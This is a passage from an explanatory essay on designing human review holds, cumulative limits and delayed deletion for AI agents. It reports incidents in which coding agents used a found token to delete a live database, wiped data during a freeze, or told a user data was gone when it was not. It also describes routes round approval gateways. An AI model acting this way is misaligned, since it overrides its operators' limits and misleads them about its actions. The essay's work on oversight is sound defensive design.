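Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded with a software update that lets its cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces the harm from delay, but whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often the remote workers had been catching mistakes. During the blackout, Waymo also told its cars to pull over and park, which is better than stopping in place. Designers should define a similar fallback in advance for any system that can't safely freeze where it is. An agent halfway through moving data, for example, might finish the current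 batch or restore the old copy.

### Holding everything

Holding every action is impractical, even when an organisation is unsure about its grades. Reviewing 960 steps an hour at 100 seconds each would take about 27 reviewers working without a break, for one agent. Most organisations could spare only one or two reviewers, who would soon stop reading. AWS lists holding everything as a common mistake.

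Unnecessary holds also make the necessary ones less effective. In the worked example, the hold on deletions was worthwhile at a catch rate of 30% but not below 17.5%. If too many trivial requests make reviewers so careless that their catch rate falls below 17.5%, the organisation loses the value of its most important hold as well as the time it spent on the others.

AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and setting stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This is a sensible starting point, though a busy agent may still make too many low-risk changes for people to review each one. Finer categories would help up to a point. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that very coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones are hard to maintain.

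An organisation can also let a reviewer approve a routine kind of action once, so that the agent can repeat it without asking again. AWS recommends tying each approval to a specific command or resource and making it easy to withdraw. But if a reviewer approves "refunds under $50", the agent can make any number of them.

### Cumulative limits

Holding only large single actions is a mistake when the harm comes from many small ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, under which an agent should ask a person when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above a spending limit. Suppose a firm sets the limit at $500 and applies it to each payment separately. An agent could then make 40 payments of $450, totaling $18,000, without the spending limit triggering a hold.

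Some attackers do this deliberately. Nannini and colleagues cite research on groups of agents that carry out attacks whose separate parts look harmless. Even without an attacker, an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the same small mistake all day. Anthropic's 0.8% figure doesn't measure how common such sequences are, because Claude judged each action on its own.

A *cumulative limit* is a limit on the running total. The system holds the next action if

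(total since the start of the period) + (size of the next action) > B

where B is the most the organisation will let the agent do without a person looking. With B at $2,000 a day, the first four payments of $450 go through and bring the total to $1,800. The fifth would bring it to $2,250, so it waits. The agent can't spend more than $2,000 in a day without someone's approval, whatever the chance of harm or the catch rate. This makes cumulative limits especially useful when nobody has a good estimate of p.

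Money is the obvious thing to count, but the organisation could also count records deleted, messages sent, accounts changed or people affected. It should count refunds and cancellations separately instead of subtracting them from the total. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly pays out $1,500 and wrongly collects $1,500 will have a total of zero.

The period over which spending is totaled also matters. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can spend $2,000 just before and another $2,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. An agent that spends $1,900 every day stays under the daily limit but spends $57,000 in 30 days, so a second limit of perhaps $10,000 a month is worth adding. All agents that draw on the same account should share one total, because ten agents with separate $2,000 limits can spend $20,000 between them.

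When the limit triggers a hold, the reviewer needs to see all five payments. A reviewer who sees only the last one will probably approve it and reset the total, which lets the agent spend another $2,000.

Under a cumulative limit, the firm can still lose money before anyone reviews the payments, $1,800 in this example. Lowering the limit, B, reduces that loss but requires more reviews. If the agent has $10,000 of legitimate payments to make each day, a limit of $2,000 already means about five reviews a day, and a limit of $500 would mean a review for nearly every payment. B should therefore be an amount the firm can afford to lose, but high enough that the agent rarely reaches it.

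## Setting how long the wait lasts

An organisation that requires an action to wait has to choose how long. For a cancel window, the wait is the time the reviewer has to stop the action. For an approval gate, it is either the minimum time before anyone may approve or the maximum time before the time-out default applies. In both cases, the starting point is how long people take to do the job. Nuclear engineers and car makers have been measuring or estimating such times for decades.

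### How nuclear plants allow for slow operators

When something breaks in a reactor, many alarms may go off at once, and the operators may not know at first which ones matter. Regulators therefore ask for plants that don't need immediate human action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the *30-minute rule*, under which the plant should stay safe without human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. If a fault develops faster than that, the safety system has to start automatically. It also needs enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to last until the operators are ready.

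ONR's 30-minute rule is based on the idea that people make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and don't yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for every fault and every plant. So 30 minutes is a round number for sizing equipment, and a plant's owner still has to show how long its own operators take, and allow 40 minutes if they need that long to work out what is wrong.

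Suppose an alarm sounds at minute 0 and operators in a simulator are ready to act by minute 18, but the owner can't count on them before minute 30. If they start on a pump at minute 30 and take 10 minutes to get it running, they finish at minute 40, 20 minutes before a deadline of minute 60. There is also a 12-minute margin between minute 18 and minute 30. Inspectors can then ask whether those margins are large enough for the uncertainty in the estimates.

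How much time people get depends on when the clock starts. ONR starts it when the operator sees that the safety system is needed, while the association of western European nuclear regulators starts it when the fault occurs. If a fault takes five minutes to trigger an alarm, operators have 30 minutes to respond after the alarm under the British definition and 25 under the European one. A company that promises "a ten-minute hold" also needs to specify when the hold starts. If it starts before the reviewer is notified, a notification that arrives three minutes late leaves the reviewer seven minutes.

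The rule has exceptions. ONR accepts that a crane driver can respond much sooner than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop. Someone watching a single agent with a stop button within reach is in a similar position. An engineer who gets a message while doing other work and has to find out what a database table holds is much more like the reactor operator. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing 60 minutes for work outside the control room, because somebody has to walk there.

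American practice is broadly similar. NRC's *Issue 27* traces the question of which safety actions must be automatic to a 1978 work item on criteria for operator actions, and the American Nuclear Society later wrote a standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, on how much time designers should allow for such actions. For one class of reactor, federal regulations (eCFR) now go further and don't let the functions needed for safety depend on human action at all. GE Vernova, the manufacturer of the BWRX-300 reactor, claims that it would need no operator action for 72 hours in the accidents it is designed to withstand.

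These rules require the machine to keep things safe for longer, rather than requiring operators to act faster. That is expensive when it means building bigger water tanks, but it usually costs almost nothing when it means an AI agent has to wait before deleting a table. ONR's rule also has an asymmetry that would suit AI agents. During the first 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system by hand, but they shouldn't be able to switch off one that is working correctly.

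### What extra minutes are worth

Nuclear analysts can roughly estimate how much the length of a wait matters with SPAR-H, a method described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report NUREG/CR-6883. It starts from a basic error rate, 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress, training and available time. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) matches SPAR-H's time levels to an older set of tables for control-room staff.

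| Time available for diagnosis | Matching time in the older tables | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | None, failure is certain | 1 in 1 |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |

Going from barely adequate to nominal time takes 10 minutes and prevents 90 errors in every 1,000 diagnoses. Going from nominal to extra time takes another 30 minutes and prevents only 9. In the earlier database example, where one deletion in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful deletion costs $200,000, the first step would save an average of $18 per deletion and the second $1.80. If the delay from each step cost between $1.80 and $18 per deletion, the organisation would want only the first step.

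Those savings are only an illustration, because the multipliers describe trained crews in reactor control rooms and partly come from expert judgement. Boring and Blackman write that the method's developers extrapolated where the older tables gave no suitable value. They add that the multipliers below 1, which lower the estimated chance of error in good conditions, were inferred without a direct link to data. They also warn that the factors may not multiply together as the method assumes.

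The basic rate doesn't transfer either. In the Anthropic experiment, paid testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, and multiplying that by ten gives 864%, which is impossible. People who miss that much probably have a bigger problem than lack of time. The shape of the table seems likely to carry over, in that going from too little time to enough helps far more than any later increase. It is hard to find out how much time is enough for a particular review.

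*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) sets out the commission's newer method. This method is a better model for setting the length of a wait because it compares the time people need with the time they have.

### Drivers taking back the wheel

Reactor operators' decisions take minutes, but for decisions that take seconds, the largest body of evidence comes from experiments in which a car drives itself and then signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from the signal, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72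 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Some of this spread has obvious causes. Drivers who were holding a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer on average, and drivers who had already done one take-over were a second faster the next time. In the few studies that compared them, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than by a visual signal alone.

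People also took longer to respond when they were given more time. In the same study, drivers with a large time budget responded 1.35 seconds later than those with a small one, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. The 2.72-second figure therefore partly reflects how long experimenters gave drivers, so it can't be taken as the time drivers need. For the same reason, a company that times its reviewers under a short deadline will get misleadingly short times.

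A quick response can also be a bad one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis measured when drivers took over, not how well, and that averages hide the drivers who took much longer. Those drivers matter most because they are the most likely to crash. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that faster take-overs were associated with harsher braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. This doesn't show that taking over faster caused the crashes, since an emergency can cause both. But drivers often have a foot on the brake before they have understood the scene.

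Zhang and colleagues discuss two earlier reviews of how much time drivers should get. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. When the car reaches something it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. The warning must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop with its hazard lights on, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the first signal. In a severe breakdown it may begin stopping immediately, and if a collision is imminent it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

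When the need for the driver is predictable, such as at a motorway exit, the car has to issue its request early enough to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and braking at the regulation's normal limit takes another 160 metres, so the request has to come at least 520 metres before the exit.

The regulation also requires the car to check throughout the journey that the driver is awake and in the seat, and to switch off any film or game on its own screens as soon as the request begins. The 10 seconds it allows are therefore for a driver who is already at the controls. A reviewer may be in a meeting when a request arrives, and few companies check whether reviewers are available.

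### The five-second proposal

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 paper by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Viteznik describes a naval officer whose screen identifies an approaching vessel as an attack boat with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the number but not to ask what else the boat might be, and she approves the strike.

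The lower end of the range comes from studies of drivers. ARI interprets them as showing that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and that they keep gaining understanding until about 7. The upper end comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where delays of about 10 seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse. Five seconds is in the middle of the driving range and well below 10.

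The minimum would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and missiles, because those have only milliseconds or seconds to work. Commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it, or demand longer waits, for example where many civilians live nearby. ARI accepts that an enemy without such a rule might gain an advantage, but says that American forces already work with slow data links, and that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems give their operators a few seconds to intervene.

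The driving studies are a weak basis for this number because they mostly measure how long people take to notice and act, while the naval officer's difficulty is understanding the situation. A driver looks up, sees the road, and usually chooses between braking and steering. The officer needs to know whether a radio signal belongs to the boat in the satellite picture, which she can't tell just by looking. People read about four words a second, so in five seconds she could read about 20 words if she did nothing else.

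Even taken at face value, the driving research supports a wait longer than 5 seconds. One review considered 7 seconds too short for a distracted driver, and the United Nations allows 10 seconds for a driver who is only being asked to take the wheel.

The 10-second upper end seems to be based on a confusion between the age of the information and the time an operator spends looking at it. If an operator's map is 10 seconds out of date, a boat travelling at 40 knots is about 200 metres from where the map shows it, so identification gets worse. An operator who spends 10 seconds looking at a live map doesn't have this problem. The combat research shows that old information is harmful, which is a good reason to keep the display current during a hold, but it is little help in deciding how long the hold should last.

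ARI's main example is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. On either figure, the crew had more than five seconds and still got it wrong. ARI concedes that the case doesn't prove a five-second minimum would have prevented the shootdown, but argues that it shows how quickly human control can become a formality. That is fair, but the case supports a longer wait or better information at least as well as a five-second minimum.

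The exclusions are also a problem when the machine misidentifies its target. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and interceptions of incoming missiles are exempt. If the exemption depends on the machine's own classification, an error in that classification also removes the protection against it. Exempting only systems that can't physically engage an aircraft would avoid this, but a Patriot can engage both aircraft and missiles.

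For the decisions that remain, the proposed five-second minimum is very low. ARI aims it mainly at attacks that aren't urgent, which could usually wait several minutes. Officers have reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds, which is four times the minimum. A five-second rule would not have changed those reviews, and could even make 20 seconds seem like ample time.

The proposal has some value as a ban on instant attacks. If a system must wait five seconds between recommending a target and firing, an operator who already has doubts gets a chance to press stop. ARI calls five seconds a floor and says commanders should build on it. But while an operator can object to an obvious mistake in that time, it is far too little to check a recommendation that looks right, which is the harder problem with AI-recommended targets.

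### Timing the actual review

A better way to set the length of the wait is to time people doing the job. The organisation gives its reviewers realistic proposals, with no deadline or a very generous one, and records how long they take to reach the correct answer. Some of the proposals should be ones to refuse, since spotting a problem may take longer than confirming that there isn't one.

The hold should match a high percentile of those times, not their average. For the earlier bell curve, with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 25, a 158-second hold covers 99% of reviews. Real response times tend to have a long tail of slow cases, as the drivers' did. If the times follow a skewed (log-normal) curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the hold must be 172 seconds to cover 99%. Organisations with enough recorded reviews can read the percentile straight from the data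 instead of assuming a curve.

They also need to add the time before the review starts. ONR expects estimates for reactor operators to include finishing their current task and making sense of the alarms. An office worker could easily take longer to start a review than to complete it. If 99% of reviewers open a request within four minutes and 99% finish within three minutes of opening it, a seven-minute hold covers at least 98% of cases. This assumes that the reviewer has only one request to deal with.

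### When requests queue

When a reviewer handles many requests, each one has to wait for those ahead of it, and this wait can be far longer than the review itself. At 5 minutes a review, one person can handle 12 requests an hour, but a queue can form even at 10 an hour because requests arrive unevenly. Several may come at once, and the reviewer can't use earlier idle time to work on them.

The simplest model of this is the *M/M/1 queue*, in which requests arrive at random, review times vary randomly around their average, and one person deals with the requests in order. If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, then

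average time to an answer = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

This includes the review itself. With μ at 12, the results are:

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Unanswered after 10 minutes | Hold that covers 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 37% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 72% | 90 minutes |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 90% | 5 hours |

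At 10 requests an hour, each request spends an average of 5 minutes in review and 25 minutes waiting for its turn. A 10-minute hold, though twice as long as the average review, would end before the reviewer answered in 72% of cases. With a cancel window, those actions would go ahead, many of them before the reviewer had opened the request, so even a careful reviewer could not stop them.

Real review times probably vary less than the model assumes, which makes its estimated waits too long. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait for a decision at 10 requests an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. But requests from AI agents often have a common cause, and the model underestimates the wait when they arrive together. Waymo's cars, for example, all asked for permission at once during the San Francisco blackout. If a faulty update makes 40 agents do the same, a single reviewer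 will take more than three hours to reach the last of them.

Shortening each review can reduce the average time to an answer by much more than the time saved per review. If a clearer screen cuts the review from 5 minutes to 4, the average time to an answer at 10 requests an hour falls from 30 minutes to 12. This only helps if reviewers still judge requests as well as before. Telling them to hurry shortens the wait by the same amount but makes their decisions worse.

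For larger numbers of holds, the organisation needs a team. A hundred holds an hour at 5 minutes each is 500 minutes of work per hour, which takes at least 9 people. Nine reviewers would be busy 93% of the time, with little time for breaks or for reconsidering an unusual case. Keeping each of them busy no more than 80% of the time takes 10.4 people, or 11 in practice.

Those two extra reviewers also shorten the wait. If the reviewers share one queue and each takes the next request when free, an answer takes 10.7 minutes on average with nine reviewers and 5.6 with eleven. But if each of the eleven has a separate queue for particular agents, the average is almost 21 minutes, because one reviewer may be idle while another has six requests waiting. Separate queues may still be worthwhile if knowing the agent makes a reviewer much faster or more accurate.

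Keeping eleven reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 46 employees, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Agents run at night and at weekends, so each post has to be covered for all 168 hours of the week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

Most organisations will respond to that figure by holding fewer actions, which is often the right choice. It is a mistake to keep the holds without enough reviewers to handle them. Two reviewers can handle at most 24 requests an hour. If the agents make 100, an approval gate will slow them to the reviewers' pace, and people will complain the same day. With a cancel window, at least 76 actions an hour will go ahead unreviewed, and nobody will complain because the agents don't have to wait for a reviewer.

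## Building the delay into a fast system

Even a well-staffed hold does nothing if an agent can take the same action by a route without one, so where the hold is placed matters at least as much as how long it lasts. In April 2026, a small company called PocketOS lost its database to an action that had a 48-hour hold on only one of the two ways to perform it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. It kept its live database on a *volume*, a virtual disk, rented from the cloud provider Railway. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume on Friday 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database.

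The account of what happened just before the deletion comes mostly from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about a day later, before he had his data back. He writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't work. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume. It needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and by his account the whole thing took nine seconds.

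Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A model's later explanation of its actions is a plausible story about its own log, so the "confession" is weak evidence about the cause.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the central facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine and called a delete command in Railway's API, the interface that programs use. Railway deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

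The two sides disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The restoration came on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

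They also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make it obvious which to pick. Most of the narrower tokens he lists restrict which projects they can reach, whereas Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do within a project.

Railway then extended its 48-hour wait to volumes deleted through the API, as *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. It could have done so earlier, because on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and lost live data. The customer, writing as antjanlaban (2026), described this in *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, not the API.

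### Where the wait has to sit

A rule in an agent's instructions works only to the extent that the model follows it. PocketOS had written such rules for its agent, and Crane believed they would protect the company. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a database during a "code and action freeze", even though its user had told it to do nothing without his approval (Fortune, 2025). Nannini and colleagues don't count an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because the model may not obey it.

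Relying on the agent's own caution has the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on when to refrain from acting. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents announced that they were refusing an irreversible action only after they had taken it, too late to prevent it. Newer models may well do better.

The software around the agent can also enforce the hold by checking each command before running it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends enforcing approvals at a gateway that the agent's calls pass through. This is much stronger than an instruction, but it covers only those calls. PocketOS's agent wrote its own request to Railway, using a token it had found on disk. A gateway that checked only the agent's official tools would not have intercepted that request. A gateway works well if it holds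 the only credentials that can perform the action, because the agent then can't find a token that bypasses it.

The safest place for the delay is in the service that carries out the action. If Railway holds every deletion for 48 hours, the hold applies equally to a coding agent, an employee in a hurry and a thief with a stolen token. But Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on the API acting immediately. A script that creates and deletes a hundred test volumes a day might now leave two hundred of them waiting for deletion, and somebody has to pay for the storage.

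*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a more general argument for changing the service. It sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Reading a file changes nothing. Some actions have an exact inverse, others can only be compensated for at a cost, as when a firm apologises for a mistaken email, and the rest are permanent. If a share ρ of a task's actions can be undone freely, then a run of n actions contains on average at least

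(1 − ρ) × n

actions that can't. With ρ at 0.9, a run of 40 actions has at least four. A better model or prompt doesn't make any of them cheaper to undo once the agent has taken them, though it may make the agent less likely to take them by mistake. Delayed deletion does make them cheaper, because for 48 hours a permanent action has an exact inverse.

### Inside a delayed deletion

Abdelwahab described Railway's mechanism in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When somebody deletes a volume through the dashboard, Railway's server records when the deletion is due, emails the account's administrators and starts a 48-hour timer. If a cancel signal arrives before the timer runs out, the server restores the volume; otherwise it destroys the data. The timer runs on Railway's servers in software that can resume after a crash, so it doesn't depend on the agent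 or anyone's laptop.

If this process hits an error, it restores the volume and reports the failure, which is the safe response. But elsewhere in the same code, the server deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or lacks the name of a user or the record of a change. A safer design would delay by default and require special permission to skip the wait.

Railway's delayed deletion is a better cancel window than most because the volume is frozen during the wait. An application that depends on the volume will presumably stop working within minutes, and people will start asking why. With most cancel windows, nothing looks wrong until the action has gone through.

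The delay can still fail. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), an anonymous customer noticed the mistake within the 48 hours and tried to reconnect the volume by hand. That couldn't work, because the way to cancel the deletion was a link in the email to administrators, and the customer lost a development database. Another customer's thread, *Production Data Loss* (2026), suggests that the window doesn't protect against someone wiping a volume's contents without deleting the volume. And if the 48 hours start on Friday evening, they end on Sunday evening, when nobody at the office may have opened the email.

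### Gates, windows and second approvers

An approval gate suits a single, recognisable action such as a deletion, and the agent must not be able to give the approval itself. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, but his own suggestion of typing the volume's name fails this test because an agent can type. A code sent to an administrator's phone is better, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages. Railway's dashboard already did something similar. Before a destructive change, the server checked that the user was an administrator and, if the account had two-factor authentication, asked for the second factor.

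Railway's own AI agent also has a gate, because it collects proposed changes for the user to review before they take effect. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported in May 2026 that this agent had erased a live database. Based on the customer's screenshots, Railway's support bot replied that the removal had only been a proposal, marked "Discarded". If the bot was right, the gate worked, even though the agent had told its user that the data was gone.

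The gate should show the reviewer information from the service's records, not from the agent. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code made a similar error because an engineer had set up a new laptop incorrectly. An agent making such an error would repeat it in its request, but the service records which volume is serving customers and can show the reviewer.

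A cancel window is better for actions that are usually right and whose mistakes somebody will probably notice. For example, a firm might hold every mass email for ten minutes and send the marketing team a copy. The email system has to run the timer, because a timer in the agent's own program can be lost when the program restarts. The weakness of a cancel window is that silence counts as approval, so if the marketing team's copy doesn't arrive, the email still goes out.

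Some actions justify a second approver, which protects against a stolen account and against one person who is confident and wrong. If each reviewer catches 30% of harmful proposals, two who judge independently will catch 51%. But if the second reviewer can see that the first said yes, and four times in five approves without judging the proposal, the combined rate is only about 34%. The service should therefore hide the first answer until the second reviewer has given theirs. It also has to check that two different people answered, because an agent that holds two employees' tokens can otherwise supply both approvals.

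### Rate limits, breakers and staged releases

A rate limit caps how many actions of one kind can happen in a given period, which gives people time to notice a problem. An agent that wrongly deletes one customer record per step, at 960 steps an hour, will have deleted 1,920 records if staff notice after two hours. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, it will have deleted 40. Like a cumulative limit, a rate limit should apply to the whole account, so that all agents share it. It can't prevent damage done by a single action, and PocketOS lost everything in one call.

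A circuit breaker needs a central point where it can close every route at once and a threshold that normal business rarely reaches. Without an automatic breaker, somebody has to decide to stop, which takes time even at a company that is trying hard.

According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an intruder using AI agents broke into Railway's build system, which turns customers' code into running programs, at 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026. Unusual requests set off an alert at 13:58. Staff halted all builds at 17:03, more than three hours later. A breaker tied to those requests could have stopped builds at 13:58, but it would also have stopped every customer's builds at every false alarm.

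The restart was also a problem. Staff replaced the stolen credential at 17:28 and later turned builds back on, believing they had contained the attack. They did not yet know that the intruder had a copy of Railway's source code and could search it for other ways in. They halted builds again at 07:22 the next morning and removed the intruder two hours later. By then the intruder had obtained secrets belonging to as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. The case supports slow restarts, because staff had closed only the first way in when they turned builds back on.

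A staged release sends a change to a few users, waits, and then sends it to the rest. The wait is part of the system that distributes the change, and it protects against mistakes that show up quickly in a small group. Suppose a firm has 100,000 customers and a new version fails for one in 1,000. Releasing it to 1% of them gives a 63% chance that at least one sees the fault during the trial, and releasing it to 5% raises that to over 99%. A staged release can't help with a change to a database that everybody shares, and it does little against harm that takes months to appear.

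### When nobody answers

Every hold needs a time limit and a default action for when it expires. AWS warns that without a time limit, agents can stall indefinitely if the reviewer is away. Choosing whether that default should be "go ahead" or "deny" is harder than it looks.

Take the deletion of a customer table again, where one in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful deletion costs $200,000. Going ahead without an answer costs an average of

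0.001 × $200,000 = $200

A good default denies the action for now, keeps the proposal, and puts it in front of someone later. If the agent only has to ask again in the morning, the delay costs $20, a tenth of the cost of going ahead. Denying the deletion permanently would be worse than going ahead, because somebody would have to rework the job for $500.

Attackers can also exploit a system that goes ahead when nobody answers. Someone who has taken over an agent could keep the reviewer busy with 200 trivial requests and put the harmful one at the end of the queue, or wait until three in the morning to send it. The one-in-1,000 figure would then be far too low for the requests that nobody answers.

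Denial can also do harm. The same flood of requests could block an urgent security repair, and at Notre-Dame the default of not calling the fire brigade wasted half an hour. An agent that is denied may also try another route, as PocketOS's agent did when its credential failed. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents under set rules, answers each denied command with a message telling the model not to try the same thing another way. That probably helps, but the model may ignore this instruction like any other.

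AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer before any default applies. If each reviewer misses one request in ten, only one in 100 reaches the default. That assumes their absences are unrelated, but both reviewers are more likely to be away on a holiday such as New Year's Day.

### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can become wrong before the agent acts on it. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting a database table at two o'clock because nothing is using it. At four a colleague connects an application to the table, and at five the agent deletes the table. If the chance of such a change is 1% an hour, a day-old approval has a 21% chance of being out of date.

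The simplest protection is to make each approval expire, perhaps after an hour for a database and much later for something that rarely changes. A more exact method is to store the conditions the reviewer relied on, such as "no connections in the past week", and have the service check them again just before it acts. The approval should also cover only the exact command the reviewer saw, so that the agent can't get approval to delete one table and then delete another.

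Some approvals rest on a false belief from the start. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a method for tracking what an agent's user has authorised, includes a test case in which the user wants to cancel a flight booking only if it is refundable. An ordinary agent wrongly treated the booking as within the 24-hour refund period. The user approved the cancellation expecting a full refund, and the agent cancelled a booking that didn't qualify for one. A longer hold would have made no difference, because the user had no reason to doubt the agent. If the airline's system had stored "only if refundable" with the approval and checked it, it would have rejected the cancellation.

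### Carrying on with other work

An agent can keep working while one of its actions is held for review. Nannini and colleagues want the software to trace which planned actions depend on the held one, suspend those, and let the others continue. They argue that organisations will otherwise cut back on oversight because it blocks too much work. When the reviewer answers, the software should check the suspended actions against current conditions before it releases them.

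Suppose an agent has a job of 100 steps at 3.75 seconds each, and a seven-minute hold begins after step 20. If the agent stops all work during the hold, the job takes about 13 minutes. If 50 of the remaining 80 steps don't depend on the held action, it can finish those while it waits, and the job takes about 10 minutes.

The difficult part is working out which steps depend on the held action. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only steps that use its output. But a step can rely on the held action without using its output, such as a data import that needs the disk space a held deletion would free. An agent might also write two hours of code assuming the reviewer will approve, and a reviewer who sees the finished work may find it harder to say no. Steps that only make sense if the reviewer approves should probably wait as well.

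A system needs a separate mechanism to stop work that is already running. *Agentao* passes a cancellation on to the tools the agent is using, but only to those that support it. A designer should find out beforehand which tools will keep running after a cancellation.

### What markets have learned from halts

Financial exchanges were pausing fast automated systems long before anyone ran AI agents. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, described it that September in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The price of the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of automatic selling, and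 it paused the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Five seconds is too short for a person to understand a crash. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that buyers came back. Trading programs must have caused most of that change, so the pause seems to have helped by letting new orders arrive, with little or no human judgement. This is also a single case, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause.

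The pause covered only one market, and individual shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover. Over about 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some of them at a penny. Traders could still sell through a route that had no pause, much as with Railway's gap between its dashboard and its API.

Current US rules can pause trading in a single share or across the whole market. Trading in a large company's shares pauses for five minutes if the price reaches the edge of a band, usually 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes, and stays there for 15 seconds. A large enough fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses the whole market.

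| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall by 13% on any of those days.

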